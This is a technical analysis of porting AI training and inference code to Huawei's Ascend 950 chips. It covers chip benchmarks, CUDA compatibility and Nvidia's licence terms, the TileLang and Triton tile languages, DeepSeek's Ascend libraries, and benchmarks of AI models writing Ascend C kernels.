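Most developers could try only the 950PR in 2026. In September, Xu told journalists that the 950DT was still in testing and that large-scale supply would start at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). Developers therefore still have little experience porting training code to the new generation.

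### SemiAnalysis's measurements

The research firm SemiAnalysis tested a 950PR in October 2026. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, measured how long memory reads took as more blocks ran at once. Each read returned the address of the next, so the chip could not overlap them.

| Blocks | Time per read |
|---|---|
| Up to 18 | about 134 nanoseconds |
| 56 | 182 nanoseconds |
| 64 | 391 nanoseconds |

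The jump between 56 and 64 blocks suggests that the chip has 56 vector cores and that any further blocks wait for a second round. This fits the chip's 28 cube cores, each of which has two vector cores.

The result suggests that someone porting CUDA code may need to lower the block count. The CUDA addition kernel described earlier starts 4,096 blocks, which would take 74 rounds on this chip if each vector core takes one block at a time. Although the code may look like CUDA, the older advice to start about one task per core and loop over the data still seems sound.

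Shan and Patel also compared how quickly each core reached different memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups, which matched the chip's two dies. The chip appears to programs as one device, but the distance between a core and its data still affects speed. In another test, they slowed down one core by giving work to others, which showed that certain groups of cores share resources.

Performance will vary among 950PR chips. Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT, with different core counts, memory capacities and cache sizes, though some may exist only for testing. Huawei sells dies that miss the full specification as weaker versions and pairs them with weaker memory. Suppose a kernel always starts 56 equal tasks, but a variant has only 48 vector cores. Eight tasks must wait for a second round, so the work takes twice as long as on a 56-core chip, even though the variant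 has only 14% fewer cores. A kernel should therefore check how many cores are available before it divides the work.

Shan and Patel call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed", a much more favourable judgement than the one the Financial Times reported in the spring. Their tests support the description of the hardware, but did not measure how long it takes to port a program.

### What "compatible with CUDA" meant

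The compatibility with CUDA that Reuters' sources praised in the 950PR could mean three quite different things:

| Meaning | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar source code | Adapts the kernel by hand and compiles it with Huawei's tools | SIMT code on the Ascend 950 |
| Automatic source translation | Runs a converter, corrects what it missed and compiles the result | HIPIFY, which converts CUDA to AMD's HIP |
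| Running CUDA programs unchanged | Ideally nothing | ZLUDA, a translation layer for other makers' GPUs |

The report carried by BNN Bloomberg does not define the term and adds only that developers could migrate their models more easily than when Huawei relied on its proprietary CANN system. Zuhair gives a more technical account in *Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers*. Huawei's updated software, which Zuhair calls CANN Next, has thread blocks, warps and kernel launches like CUDA's, and is not a translation layer.

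That is the first meaning in the table, and it matches the chip design Huawei had announced six months earlier. Zuhair goes further and describes the new functions as nearly drop-in replacements. That may be fair for simple thread-based kernels, but it overstates how easily matrix and attention kernels can be ported, since they still need explicit flags.

Some of the improvement may not involve CUDA kernels, because the sources spoke of migrating models and many developers use CUDA mainly through PyTorch. By May 2026 Huawei had matched more than 2,300 PyTorch functions to the standard versions, according to Zhang. Its feature for running whole compiled models faster covered a little over 40 models. Chen and colleagues could not get that feature to work for their language model.

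Compatibility probably helped to win orders. Large technology firms had been reluctant to buy the 910C in quantity, and the new chip offered only slightly more raw computing power, so something else must have made it more attractive. But faster responses and official pressure are also plausible reasons. Customers had received samples only in January, and the report appeared in late March, so they could have tested some of their models by then but could hardly have moved their whole operations.

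### Nvidia's licence on translation layers

Running CUDA programs unchanged would also raise a legal problem. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA release 13.3, forbids users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the output of CUDA's tools to translate it for another company's platform. A separate clause limits use of the toolkit to developing applications for systems with Nvidia GPUs.

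Nvidia's ban on CUDA translation layers is not new. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* found it in the files that come with CUDA 11.6 and later, but not with 11.4 or 11.5. The ban appeared to target projects such as ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers.

The clause concerns compiled output and does not mention rewriting one's own source code for another chip. Developers also keep the rights to their own applications. A team that rewrites its own CUDA kernel in Ascend C therefore faces much less legal risk than one that takes apart a compiled Nvidia program. Automatic translation of one's own source also seems to fall outside the clause, though using Nvidia's toolkit during the conversion could conflict with the limit on what the toolkit may be used for. The licence bans reverse engineering Nvidia's closed libraries for any reason.

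These are interpretations of a contract under Delaware law, and a court might disagree. Still, the terms give Huawei a reason to prefer similar source code over a translation layer. Huawei's licence for CANN has much the same restriction in the other direction.

### The claim of four million developers

Reports sometimes credit CANN with four million developers, which would suggest a large community is ready to help. Li Yongle, who runs Huawei's open-source computing business, gave the figure in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press. Meng Wanzhou, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, gave the same number for the end of 2025 in her message for the annual report.

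Both counted developers for Ascend as a whole, not for CANN, and neither explained who qualifies. The total could include people who registered once, took a course, or only use PyTorch on an Ascend machine. In 2023, Huawei put the total at 1.8 million, according to Huawei Central's *Huawei Ascend AI exceeds 1.8 million global developers* (2023). Huawei Update's *Huawei Kunpeng and Ascend AI developers exceeded 3.5 million* gave a combined total for Ascend and Kunpeng, Huawei's line of CPUs.

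The figures for CANN itself are far smaller. In February 2026 a Huawei vice-president said the open-source version had attracted 13,000 developers (Zhang, *第四届北京人工智能产业创新发展大会举办,沉浸式体验解锁AI未来生活*, 2026). By September the CANN community had a little over 5,200 monthly active users (Eastmoney, *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态*, 2026), or about 0.13% of four million.

Nvidia's headline figure of more than 7.5 million developers is just as broad. NVIDIA's *Business*, part of its annual filing, counts those who use CUDA "and our other software tools". For CUDA alone, NVIDIA's *2026 Highlights* (2026) quotes Forbes as giving more than four million. That figure is narrower in scope than Huawei's four million, which covers all of Ascend. The two broad totals are more comparable, and Nvidia's is nearly twice as large. Neither company says how many of these developers write kernels.

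The monthly figure is the most useful for someone stuck on a faulty operator, because it comes closest to counting the people who might answer a question or supply a fix. Eastmoney also reported that outside developers now outnumber Huawei's own in the CANN community. If that is also true of its active users, at least 2,600 of them work outside Huawei.

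## Writing kernels once for several chips

A developer who writes a kernel in CUDA and then in Ascend C does much of the work twice, and has to do it again to support a third make of chip. Tile languages let developers reuse some of that work across chips. The developer describes how to divide the data into tiles and what to compute with them, and a compiler turns this description into code for a particular chip.

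The approach relies on the fact that nearly every kernel, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, copies tiles into fast memory, does some arithmetic and copies the result back. *TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern the dataflow and separates it from scheduling, which means deciding which threads handle which data, how to arrange the data in memory, which hardware instructions to use, and how to overlap copying with calculation. The dataflow can often stay the same on a new chip, but the scheduling usually has to change.

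### Matrix multiplication in tiles

The kernel below calculates `y = x @ w`, the line from earlier, for two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of half-precision numbers. It calculates y in tiles of 128 by 128. The steps are written in plain words, with the names of the matching TileLang operations on the right.

```
matmul(x, w, y):                           # runs once per output tile
    x_tile = room for 128 × 64 numbers     # T.alloc_shared
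    w_tile = room for 64 × 128 numbers     # T.alloc_shared
    sums = room for 128 × 128 numbers      # T.alloc_fragment
    set sums to zero                       # T.clear

    for each of 64 steps, in 3 stages:     # T.Pipelined
        copy the next tile of x to x_tile  # T.copy
        copy the next tile of w to w_tile  # T.copy
        sums = sums + x_tile @ w_tile      # T.gemm

    copy sums to the output tile in y      # T.copy
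```

The source contains no thread numbers, flags or barriers, because the compiler adds whatever the chip needs.

There are 4,096 / 128 = 32 output tiles in each direction, or 1,024 in total. Each tile depends on 128 full rows of x and 128 full columns of w. These two blocks take up 1 MiB each and are too large for the fast memory, so the kernel works through 64 numbers of each row and column at a time, in 4,096 / 64 = 64 steps.

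The memory it needs is easy to work out. One KiB is 1,024 bytes, the unit that Huawei's documents call a KB.

- An input tile has 128 × 64 numbers of two bytes each, which makes 16 KiB.
- Each step uses one tile of x and one of w, or 32 KiB.
- With three pipeline stages, the kernel keeps the tiles for three steps in memory at once, so that it can copy later tiles while it multiplies the current ones. This takes 96 KiB.
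- The sums have four bytes each to limit rounding errors, so 128 × 128 of them take 64 KiB.

Larger output tiles need more fast memory but reduce the amount of data to read. With 128 by 128 tiles, the kernel reads each input matrix 32 times, once for every row or column of output tiles. These reads total 2 GiB, although the two matrices together take only 64 MiB.

| Output tile | Number of tiles | Memory for sums | Memory for three stages | Total data read |
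|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 16 KiB | 48 KiB | 4 GiB |
| 128 × 128 | 1,024 | 64 KiB | 96 KiB | 2 GiB |
| 256 × 128 | 512 | 128 KiB | 144 KiB | 1.5 GiB |
| 256 × 256 | 256 | 256 KiB | 192 KiB | 1 GiB |

### Why one tile size does not suit every chip

Suppose one chip has 160 KiB of fast memory for input tiles and another has 128 KiB. The 256 by 128 version with three stages needs 144 KiB, so it runs only on the first chip. On the second chip, the programmer can switch to two stages, which need 96 KiB but leave less time to hide delays, or to smaller tiles, which mean reading more data. The kernel works on both chips, but with different settings and speeds.

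Ascend adds another complication by dividing its fast memory into separate buffers. On an Nvidia GPU, the tiles of x and w share one memory, so a large tile of x can use space that a small tile of w leaves free. In an Ascend cube core, x and w go to L0A and L0B, so one buffer can be full while the other is half empty.

The vector cores' memory is also limited. Suppose the kernel also has to apply a function to every sum, which only the vector cores can do. Double buffering needs room for two tiles of sums (128 KiB) and two half-precision output tiles (64 KiB). These fill the 910B's 192 KiB Unified Buffer, leaving no room for an intermediate result. The 950's buffer is 56 KiB larger, which is still too little for another full tile of sums. The programmer would have to split the tile, for example between the two vector cores that belong to each cube core. An Nvidia GPU can often apply such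 a function while the sums are still in its registers.

The number of cores matters too. The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested has 28 cube cores, which would process 1,024 equal tiles in 37 rounds and be busy almost 99% of the time. If the memories could hold 256 by 256 tiles, there would be only 256 of them. They would take 10 rounds, with just four cores busy in the last, so the cores would be idle about 9% of the time. On the 910B, which has 20 cores, the same 256 tiles would leave the cores idle only 1.5% of the time.

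Main memory can be an even bigger limit. At the 950PR's 1.6 TB per second, reading 2 GiB takes about 1.3 milliseconds, while the multiplication takes only about 0.27 milliseconds if 16-bit arithmetic runs at half the chip's FP8 speed. The 950DT, with its faster memory, could read the data in 0.54 milliseconds. Both chips therefore need their cache to supply most of the tiles, but the 950PR depends on it much more. TileLang's `T.use_swizzle` setting changes the order in which the kernel computes output tiles so that it reuses more cached data.

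Developers can leave tile sizes and the number of pipeline stages as parameters and test several combinations on each chip. This is much less work than rewriting the kernel, but it requires access to each chip.

### How TileLang source becomes chip code

TileLang began at Peking University, and DeepSeek later developed it for production use, according to 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*. Its compiler uses parts of Apache TVM, an open-source compiler for machine learning that Tianqi Chen's team at the University of Washington created. TileLang turns a kernel into a program for a chip in these steps:

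1. A parser reads the Python-like source and converts it into a tree of operations.
2. The compiler translates the tree into TVM's intermediate representation, a form between source code and machine instructions.
3. It optimizes this form, choosing memory layouts, dividing the work and overlapping copies with calculations.
4. A code generator writes the result as source code for the chip, such as CUDA C++ for Nvidia, HIP for AMD or Ascend C for Huawei.
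5. The chip maker's own compiler turns that code into machine instructions.

The last steps of compiling a kernel for Ascend can follow two routes. AscendNPU IR's *TileLang Integration* describes one that generates Ascend C together with PTO, Huawei's instructions for working with tiles. The other skips Ascend C and goes through AscendNPU IR, the intermediate form used by Huawei's BiSheng compiler.

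In the third step, the compiler begins to treat the chips differently. From a single `T.Pipelined` line in the source, it generates code that overlaps copying and calculation on each chip. On Nvidia's Ampere chips, it inserts special copy instructions and sets when the threads wait for them. On the newer Hopper chips, it divides the threads into producers, which fetch tiles, and consumers, which process them, and adds barriers between the two groups. On Ascend, it has to coordinate the transfer engines, the cube unit and the vector unit.

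The compiler also has to choose suitable instructions. Wang and colleagues list three ways to multiply 8-bit numbers on an Nvidia RTX 3090, which reach 17.8 trillion, 71.2 trillion and 284 trillion operations per second. A compiler that picked the slowest could therefore make a kernel up to 16 times slower without changing its result.

For matrix multiplication, much of this knowledge comes from existing libraries. On Nvidia chips, `T.gemm` calls Nvidia's CUTLASS, and on AMD chips it uses AMD's library and hand-written code. Experts wrote and tuned this code separately for each maker's chips. TileLang programmers needn't repeat that work, but TileLang's developers need an equivalent for every chip they support.

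| Part | Shared or separate |
|---|---|
| Python-like language and parser | Shared |
| TVM's intermediate representation | Shared |
| Loading and starting compiled kernels | Mostly shared |
| Matrix multiplication instructions | Separate for each maker, sometimes for each generation |
| Memory layouts and synchronization | Separate |
| Code generator | Separate |
| Best tile sizes and number of stages | Often different for each chip |

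雷峰网 reports that adding a chip to TileLang means writing a new target backend, which contains the rules and instructions for that hardware. The software that compiles, loads and starts the kernels stays the same. TileLang's support is most complete for Nvidia chips. It also officially supports AMD and Apple chips and the Ascend 950, while separate projects adapt it to Chinese chips from MetaX, Moore Threads and Hygon.

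The official Ascend support is for the new 950 generation. Companies with the 910B or 910C can't assume that a kernel from DeepSeek's release will compile for those chips, and even if it does, it may need different tiles. This affects many buyers, since Huawei kept making the 910C in 2026.

### Triton and its Ascend version

Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, is older than TileLang and has many more existing kernels. Triton programmers also write Python-like code for a tile of data, but they leave more to the compiler. A Triton kernel loads tiles, multiplies them with `tl.dot` and stores the result, without specifying which fast memory should hold each tile.

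Wang and colleagues argue that this makes Triton easy to learn but limits experts. For example, a Triton programmer can set the number of pipeline stages but cannot define a completely different pipeline. TileLang lets programmers specify which memory holds each tile and, where necessary, control individual threads.

Triton's source is more portable because it hides the chip's memories, so the code doesn't refer to buffers that another chip lacks. But the compiler then has to manage Ascend's many separate buffers, and it may do so poorly. A TileLang programmer can manage them directly, but the more precisely the source describes one chip's memory, the less of it can be reused on another.

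Huawei has published Triton-Ascend, which compiles Triton kernels for Ascend. A typical GPU version of the matrix multiplication above would start 1,024 tasks, one per output tile. Huawei advises starting one task per core instead, which would mean 28 tasks on the tested 950PR. Sixteen of them would process 37 tiles each, and the other 12 would process 36 each. A developer could keep the formula for each tile but would need new code to distribute the tiles among the tasks.

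PyTorch's compiler can generate Triton kernels for GPUs automatically, which gives Triton a practical advantage over TileLang. Much of the slowdown that Chen and colleagues found in their small language model on Ascend came from the lack of a working compiled version. If Triton-Ascend becomes reliable enough for PyTorch's compiler to use, it could speed up programs whose developers have never written a kernel. A team that already has Triton kernels would probably also start with Triton-Ascend, since moving to TileLang means rewriting them.

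### DeepSeek's path from V3.2-Exp to Ascend

DeepSeek published its first TileLang kernels in September 2025 with V3.2-Exp, an experimental model that uses sparse attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones. In sparse attention, a step that takes less compute first scores the earlier tokens, a top-k operator selects those with the highest scores, and the attention kernel processes only these. Few chip makers had ready-made kernels for this new method, so DeepSeek had to write its own.

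On 29 September 2025, the day of DeepSeek's release, TileLang's developers announced two backends for Huawei chips, one through Ascend C and one through AscendNPU IR. TileLang therefore had basic Ascend support a year before DeepSeek's larger release.

DeepSeek then used TileLang for most of the operators used to train its V4 models, according to 龙's *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. V4 was reportedly trained on Nvidia chips, so this shows that TileLang can support a large training project, but not that it can do so on Ascend.

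On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of TileLang and five libraries. 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* that each corresponds to a component DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia chips.

| Library | What it does | Where DeepSeek keeps the Ascend version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices | Separate repository |
| DeepEP | Moves data between chips, mainly tokens on their way to and from experts | Separate repository |
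| FlashMLA | Calculates sparse attention, which helps with long texts | Main repository |
| TileKernels | Handles element-by-element work and rearranges data in memory | Main repository |
| DeepSelect | Filters data, such as picking the highest scores | Main repository |

The libraries cover most of the work in a mixture-of-experts model. In a typical layer, DeepSelect could choose the tokens for FlashMLA to process, TileKernels could assign each token to experts, DeepEP could send the tokens to them, and DeepGEMM could run the experts' matrix multiplications.

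TileKernels also converts numbers to FP8 and FP4, among other tasks. In *TileKernels*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) thank Huawei for technical support and engineering expertise in developing the TileKernels backend for Ascend. DeepSeek said Huawei had given it full support and that the two companies were jointly developing a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips. 凤凰网 reported in *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) that DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, its code for serving models on Ascend, on 1 December.

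Shan and Patel think the September release resulted from a trade. Huawei needed a leading AI company to prove that its chips could train and run large models, and DeepSeek could not buy enough computing power. Most other companies have less to offer Huawei and will probably get less help from its engineers. They can still benefit from the published code, especially if their models resemble DeepSeek's.

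### Results on Nvidia and on Ascend

DeepSeek said that in many key tests, its Ascend components came close to the limits of the hardware. It gave no figures in the announcement, but has published some for FlashMLA. The table shows these and two older sets of results for Nvidia chips, all in trillions of operations per second.

| Library and task | Date | Chip | Speed | Share of the stated hardware limit |
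|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGEMM, matrix multiplication | April 2025 | Nvidia H800 | up to 1,550 | – |
| FlashMLA, prefill | September 2025 | Nvidia | up to 640 | – |
| FlashMLA, decode | September 2025 | Nvidia | up to 410 | – |
| FlashMLA, prefill | September 2026 | Ascend 950 | 410 | 95% |
| FlashMLA, decode | September 2026 | Ascend 950 | 360 | 83% |
| FlashMLA, prefill | November 2026 | Ascend 950 | 425 | 98.5% |
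| FlashMLA, decode | November 2026 | Ascend 950 | 372 | 86.1% |

The Nvidia figures come from DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM* and *FlashMLA*, and the Ascend figures come from 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026). The number 410 is both the decode speed on Nvidia in 2025 and the prefill speed on Ascend in 2026. The kernels changed between these dates, so dividing one figure by another would not compare the chips fairly.

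All four Ascend percentages imply the same hardware limit of about 432 trillion operations per second (for example, 425 / 0.985). This is less than half of the 950's advertised 1 PFLOPS in FP8, as expected if the kernel multiplies matrices using 16-bit numbers.

Decode is further from the limit than prefill because the kernel has more to do besides multiplying. It reads stored data about earlier tokens in FP8 or FP4. These formats save memory and bandwidth, but the kernel must convert the data to a 16-bit format before sending it to the cube unit. 东方财富网 suggests that this conversion, memory bandwidth and synchronization between cores can all slow the cube unit.

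Between September and November, prefill became about 3.7% faster and decode 3.3% faster. The new version also added a fused kernel that combines attention with several small operations before and after it, so users may gain more than these percentages. But these speedups are for the attention operator alone. If attention takes 30% of a model's running time, making it 3.7% faster saves about 1% of the total.

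FlashMLA's speed is also weak evidence of TileLang's performance. 雷峰网 describes a comparison of attention kernels on Nvidia's H100 that lists FlashMLA and TileLang separately. Unless the Ascend version of FlashMLA is written in TileLang, its results show how fast a carefully tuned kernel can run on Ascend, but not how fast a kernel compiled from TileLang can run there.

The published results for TileLang itself come mainly from chips other than Ascend. Wang and colleagues found that TileLang kernels on Nvidia and AMD GPUs were about as fast as the makers' own libraries, and sometimes faster. 雷峰网 reports that TileLang beat Triton and matched Nvidia's matrix library cuBLAS on an H100, and that a TileLang version of the top-k operator from V3.2 ran 2 to 20 times as fast as plain PyTorch. PyTorch is a fairly weak baseline here because its general-purpose operator was not designed for this task.

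DeepSeek said that its version of TileLang offers high-level programming on Ascend without losing hardware performance. Testing this would require running the same operator, written in TileLang and in well-tuned Ascend C, on the same chip with the same data sizes. Without such a test, good results on Nvidia suggest but don't prove that TileLang can do well on Ascend, where the backend is newer and has to manage separate buffers and cores that Nvidia's chips don't have.

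### How much simpler the programming is

DeepSeek claims that TileLang has "a simpler programming model" than CUDA, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). This is plausible for an individual kernel. 雷峰网 reports that a matrix multiplication takes a little over 30 lines in TileLang, compared with more than 500 in CUDA. The CUDA figure must refer to a highly tuned kernel, because a slow but correct one takes far fewer lines. The saving should be at least as valuable on Ascend, where even simple kernels take more code.

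A simpler language does not necessarily let developers use one program for every chip. DeepSeek said that every TileLang operator used in its training has a corresponding high-performance implementation on Ascend, which could mean the same source with different settings or a second kernel that does the same job. 雷峰网 opens its article with the broader claim that one set of code can run on all chips.

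Both probably happen. DeepGEMM and DeepEP have separate Ascend repositories, but DeepEP's code would have been hard to share between the two chips anyway. According to its installation instructions, the Nvidia version requires NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, and NVLink, its connection between GPUs. Ascend uses a different library and different links, and a language for arranging tiles inside a chip can't remove that difference.

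Small kernels can be specific to one chip too. Huawei's introductory example in AscendNPU IR's *TileLang接入* adds two vectors of 4,096 numbers. The kernel copies them to the Unified Buffer and adds them with `npuir_add`, an Ascend operation. To run it on an Nvidia chip, a developer would have to replace that line and choose a memory other than the Unified Buffer, a small change that leaves two versions to maintain.

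xLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, keeps its TileLang kernels for Ascend in their own folder. The surrounding code that starts them is also specific to the chip. Developers can add a new combination of settings to an existing kernel without writing another one, but its guide tells them to build and test their changes in an Ascend environment.

tile-ai's *TileLang-Ascend* compares the three levels of memory on a GPU with their nearest counterparts on Ascend. This helps programmers who know one chip learn the other. It also means that much of what they learn about TileLang carries over, even when a particular kernel doesn't.

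Tests may carry over between chips better than kernels do. MetaX has its own version of DeepSeek's library, and *TileKernels Metax* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists PyTorch reference implementations alongside the kernels. Developers can compare each chip's results with the same reference instead of working out the correct answers again, though the tolerances may still have to differ.

Suppose a team needs 50 kernels for three makes of chip, and writing and tuning each kernel by hand takes 10 days per chip. The total is 1,500 working days. If TileLang reduces the first version of each kernel to six days and each adaptation to another chip to two days, the total falls to 50 × (6 + 2 + 2) = 500 days. If half of the kernels have to be written from scratch for each chip, at six days each, the total is 25 × 10 + 25 × 18 = 700 days. These figures are invented, but they show that a tile language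 can save a lot of work even if much of the code isn't portable.

TileKernels' MIT licence also makes it easier to support several chips because, unlike CANN's licence, it lets anyone adapt the code for any hardware. A company could adapt a TileKernels operator for MetaX, or keep Nvidia and Ascend versions side by side. The company would still need CANN to run the Ascend version.

This does reduce the work of porting, and it doesn't depend on government pressure or a shortage of Nvidia chips. But DeepSeek's Ascend release came five months after the Financial Times reported Huawei's $12 billion forecast, so it cannot explain the orders behind that figure. It is more likely to affect purchases from 2027 on, particularly by companies whose models use the same operators as DeepSeek's.

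## Using AI models to write Ascend kernels

In July 2025, the best AI model on Ascend C wrote correct kernels for 7 of 285 tasks on its first try. By October 2026, a Huawei system built around existing models had produced kernels for all 53 operators in another test set, and these kernels passed about 98% of the hidden test cases. The two tests differ, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but much of the improvement came from giving models information about Ascend and letting them test and repair their code on a real chip.

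### Why early attempts failed

AI models have had little public Ascend C code to learn from, so they write it less reliably than CUDA. *CANNBOT-CAKE*, a paper from Huawei (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), reports that when models had one attempt at each kernel, at most 2.1% of their Ascend C kernels worked, compared with 44.2–52.6% of their CUDA kernels.

These figures match the results in *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025), which tested seven models on the same 285 tasks for an Nvidia L20 and an Ascend 910B2, giving them an addition kernel as the only example.

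| Model | Version | Correct in CUDA | Correct in Ascend C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 52.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 47.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | April 2025 | 44.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 23.2% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | April 2025 | 22.5% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | 21.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | November 2024 | 15.8% | 1.8% |

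The range in the Huawei paper covers only the three models that did best on CUDA. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better on Ascend C, at 2.5% against 2.1%, a difference of one kernel. All six of Claude Sonnet 4's correct Ascend C kernels were activation functions, which are simple element-by-element operators. Giving the model five attempts per task raised its success rate only to 3.9%.

Most of the Ascend C code did not compile. In about three quarters of these failures, the error message included "no member named", which usually means that the code used a function that doesn't exist. For example, one model's softmax kernel called `AscendC::Softmax`.

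Better examples helped with some operators. When the prompt contained a kernel of the same type as the task, the share of correct matrix multiplication kernels rose from zero to between 23.5% and 35.3% for three models. Their share for normalization and reduction (operators such as sums and maximums) stayed at zero.

All of these models are more than a year old, but *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (August 2026) still described the success rate for a single attempt at Ascend C as near zero. It also found that many failed kernels were near misses, which compiled but gave wrong numbers because of rounding, alignment or mistakes at the edges of tiles. Repairing such a kernel can make more sense than starting again.

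### How a model tests and improves a kernel

Newer systems therefore give the model many attempts, usually in a loop like this:

1. A developer supplies the formula, the data sizes and number formats, and a reference program that calculates the right answers, usually in PyTorch.
2. The model writes the kernel and a program for the CPU that chooses the tile size and divides the work among the cores.
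3. The compiler either accepts the code or returns error messages.
4. A script runs the kernel on test inputs and counts how many results agree with the reference, within a tolerance.
5. A profiler measures how long the kernel takes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AscendGYM*, run each kernel eight times, ignore the first three runs and average the rest.
6. The model uses the errors or timings to revise the code, then goes back to step 3.

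*AgenticCANN* gives the example of a kernel for GELU, a common activation function. The first version did not compile because it used an undeclared name. The corrected version ran in 48.81 milliseconds. Double buffering reduced this to 45.07 and a different tile length to 36.12, 26% less than the first working version.

A kernel that compiles may still fail when it runs. One AI-written kernel for LayerNorm, which rescales a neural network's intermediate values, compiled but crashed because it copied 100 bytes when the size had to be a multiple of 32. After receiving this rule, the AI model padded the data to 128 bytes.

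Tests for correctness also vary. Wen, Liu and colleagues used five random inputs per task and allowed errors of about 1%. *CANN Bench* uses 20 public and 80 hidden cases per operator. At least half of the public cases have awkward data sizes, and some include infinite values. A given success rate is therefore easier to achieve on the first test than on the second.

### AscendCraft

In AscendCraft, which Wen and colleagues presented in January 2026, the model first writes the kernel in a small Python-like language that the researchers designed for this purpose, instead of starting with Ascend C. The program specifies the number of cores, the tile size and the three stages of copying in, computing and copying out, but leaves out details such as padding. Human experts wrote sample programs for each category of operator.

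The model then translates its program into Ascend C in four passes:

1. It writes the CPU program that sets the tile size and starts the kernel.
2. It sets up the buffers and queues.
3. It translates each copying or computing block into a separate function.
4. It adds padding where the data is not aligned.

AscendCraft uses a language model to translate the code, which can introduce new mistakes. It compiles the code after each pass so that the model can fix errors before continuing. TileLang uses an ordinary compiler for this translation.

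AscendCraft was tested on an Ascend 910B2 with 52 kernels from MultiKernelBench. Of these, 51 compiled, 47 gave correct results and 24 were at least as fast as plain PyTorch. All five reduction kernels were correct, but none reached 80% of PyTorch's speed.

The 90.4% success rate is not directly comparable with the 2.1% in the Huawei paper because AscendCraft's test left out matrix multiplication, convolution and complete models, which are among the harder tasks. On the easier set, Wen and colleagues reported a 13% success rate for Claude Sonnet 4 when it wrote Ascend C directly, so 90.4% is still a large improvement.

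AscendCraft also produced correct kernels for two new operators from a DeepSeek paper on its first try. The kernels ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as plain PyTorch. An experienced Ascend C developer then spent up to a day improving them with help from an AI model, and raised the speed-ups to 15.9 and 7.2.

### AgenticCANN

AgenticCANN, from researchers in Hong Kong, lets an AI model write Ascend C directly but supplies expert notes at each stage. The notes cover the programming model, common operator patterns, hardware limits, tiling, available functions and examples of working kernels. The AI model gets all the notes for its first draft, then only the parts it needs. To fix a compilation error, for instance, it gets the hardware limits, functions and examples. An expert needs five to eight hours to prepare notes for a new type of operator.

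The researchers used DeepSeek-V4 models and an Ascend 910B. Without notes about Ascend, none of the attempts to write a LayerNorm kernel worked. Notes on the programming model raised the success rate to 40%, and notes on hardware limits raised it to 60%. With all the notes, it reached 90%. Since the researchers changed only the notes, this is good evidence that missing knowledge about Ascend caused many of the failures.

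In a larger test, the notes raised the success rate on element-by-element kernels from 8 of 14 (57%) to 12 of 14 (86%). A repeat of the run without notes solved nine, so part of the difference could be chance. The test originally had 54 operators, but about 40 used up the budget for model calls and do not appear in the results. Attention failed in every configuration, partly because the model could not divide the scores into tiles that fit the buffer. The 86% is therefore weak evidence about the kernels that are hardest to port.

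An agent that could freely read, edit and compile files produced the fastest GELU kernel, at 30.37 milliseconds, but it used 4.18 million tokens and hardly improved on its first version. The simpler loop described above used 350,000 tokens, and its final kernel took 36.12 milliseconds.

CANN Bench cites two other systems that benefited from Ascend-specific help. EvoKernel stores lessons from earlier attempts and raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83% on its own test. AscendKernelGen uses a model trained specifically for Ascend. With that model, the share of medium-difficulty tasks with at least one compilable kernel in ten attempts rose from zero to 95.5%.

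### Speed-ups and hardware limits

AgenticCANN's largest speed-up was 6.65 times, for a normalization kernel in a small Pangu language model. Normalization took about 11% of the model's running time, so the faster kernel would save about 9% of the total (11% × (1 − 1 / 6.65)). The paper's estimate is similar, at 8–10%. This saving is a rough estimate, because in the paper's detailed timings normalization took 1,102 of 5,083 milliseconds, or 22%.

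A large speed-up can also mean the original was slow. Plain PyTorch may run a calculation as dozens of small kernels, and a fused kernel can easily beat that while still using the chip poorly. Speed-ups change when the baseline does. CANN Bench gives the example of a kernel that is twice as fast as Huawei's current software but only 1.4 times as fast as the next version.

To address this, CANN Bench includes a hardware limit in its score. For each test case, it calculates how long the cube unit, the vector unit and the transfer engines would each need at full speed, assuming the best possible tiling. These can work at the same time, so the limit is the longest of the three times. In 63% of the cases, the limit comes from moving data rather than arithmetic.

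The speed score is

(B − L) / ((B − L) + (K − L))

where B is the time the existing implementation takes, L is the hardware limit and K is the new kernel's time. A kernel that matches the existing implementation gets 0.5, and one that reaches the limit gets 1. If B is 100 microseconds, L is 20 and K is 60, the score is 80 / (80 + 40), or about 0.67.

Each operator is worth up to 100 points: 20 for compiling, up to 30 for correct results and up to 50 for speed. A kernel that is always correct and exactly as fast as the existing one gets 75 points (20 + 30 + 25).

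A weak baseline can still raise the score. Suppose a kernel takes 100 microseconds and the hardware limit is 20:

| Existing implementation | Speed-up | Speed score | Kernel time compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 microseconds | 1× | 0.50 | 5× |
| 400 microseconds | 4× | 0.83 | 5× |

The kernel is the same in both rows. The last column shows most clearly how much room for improvement remains.

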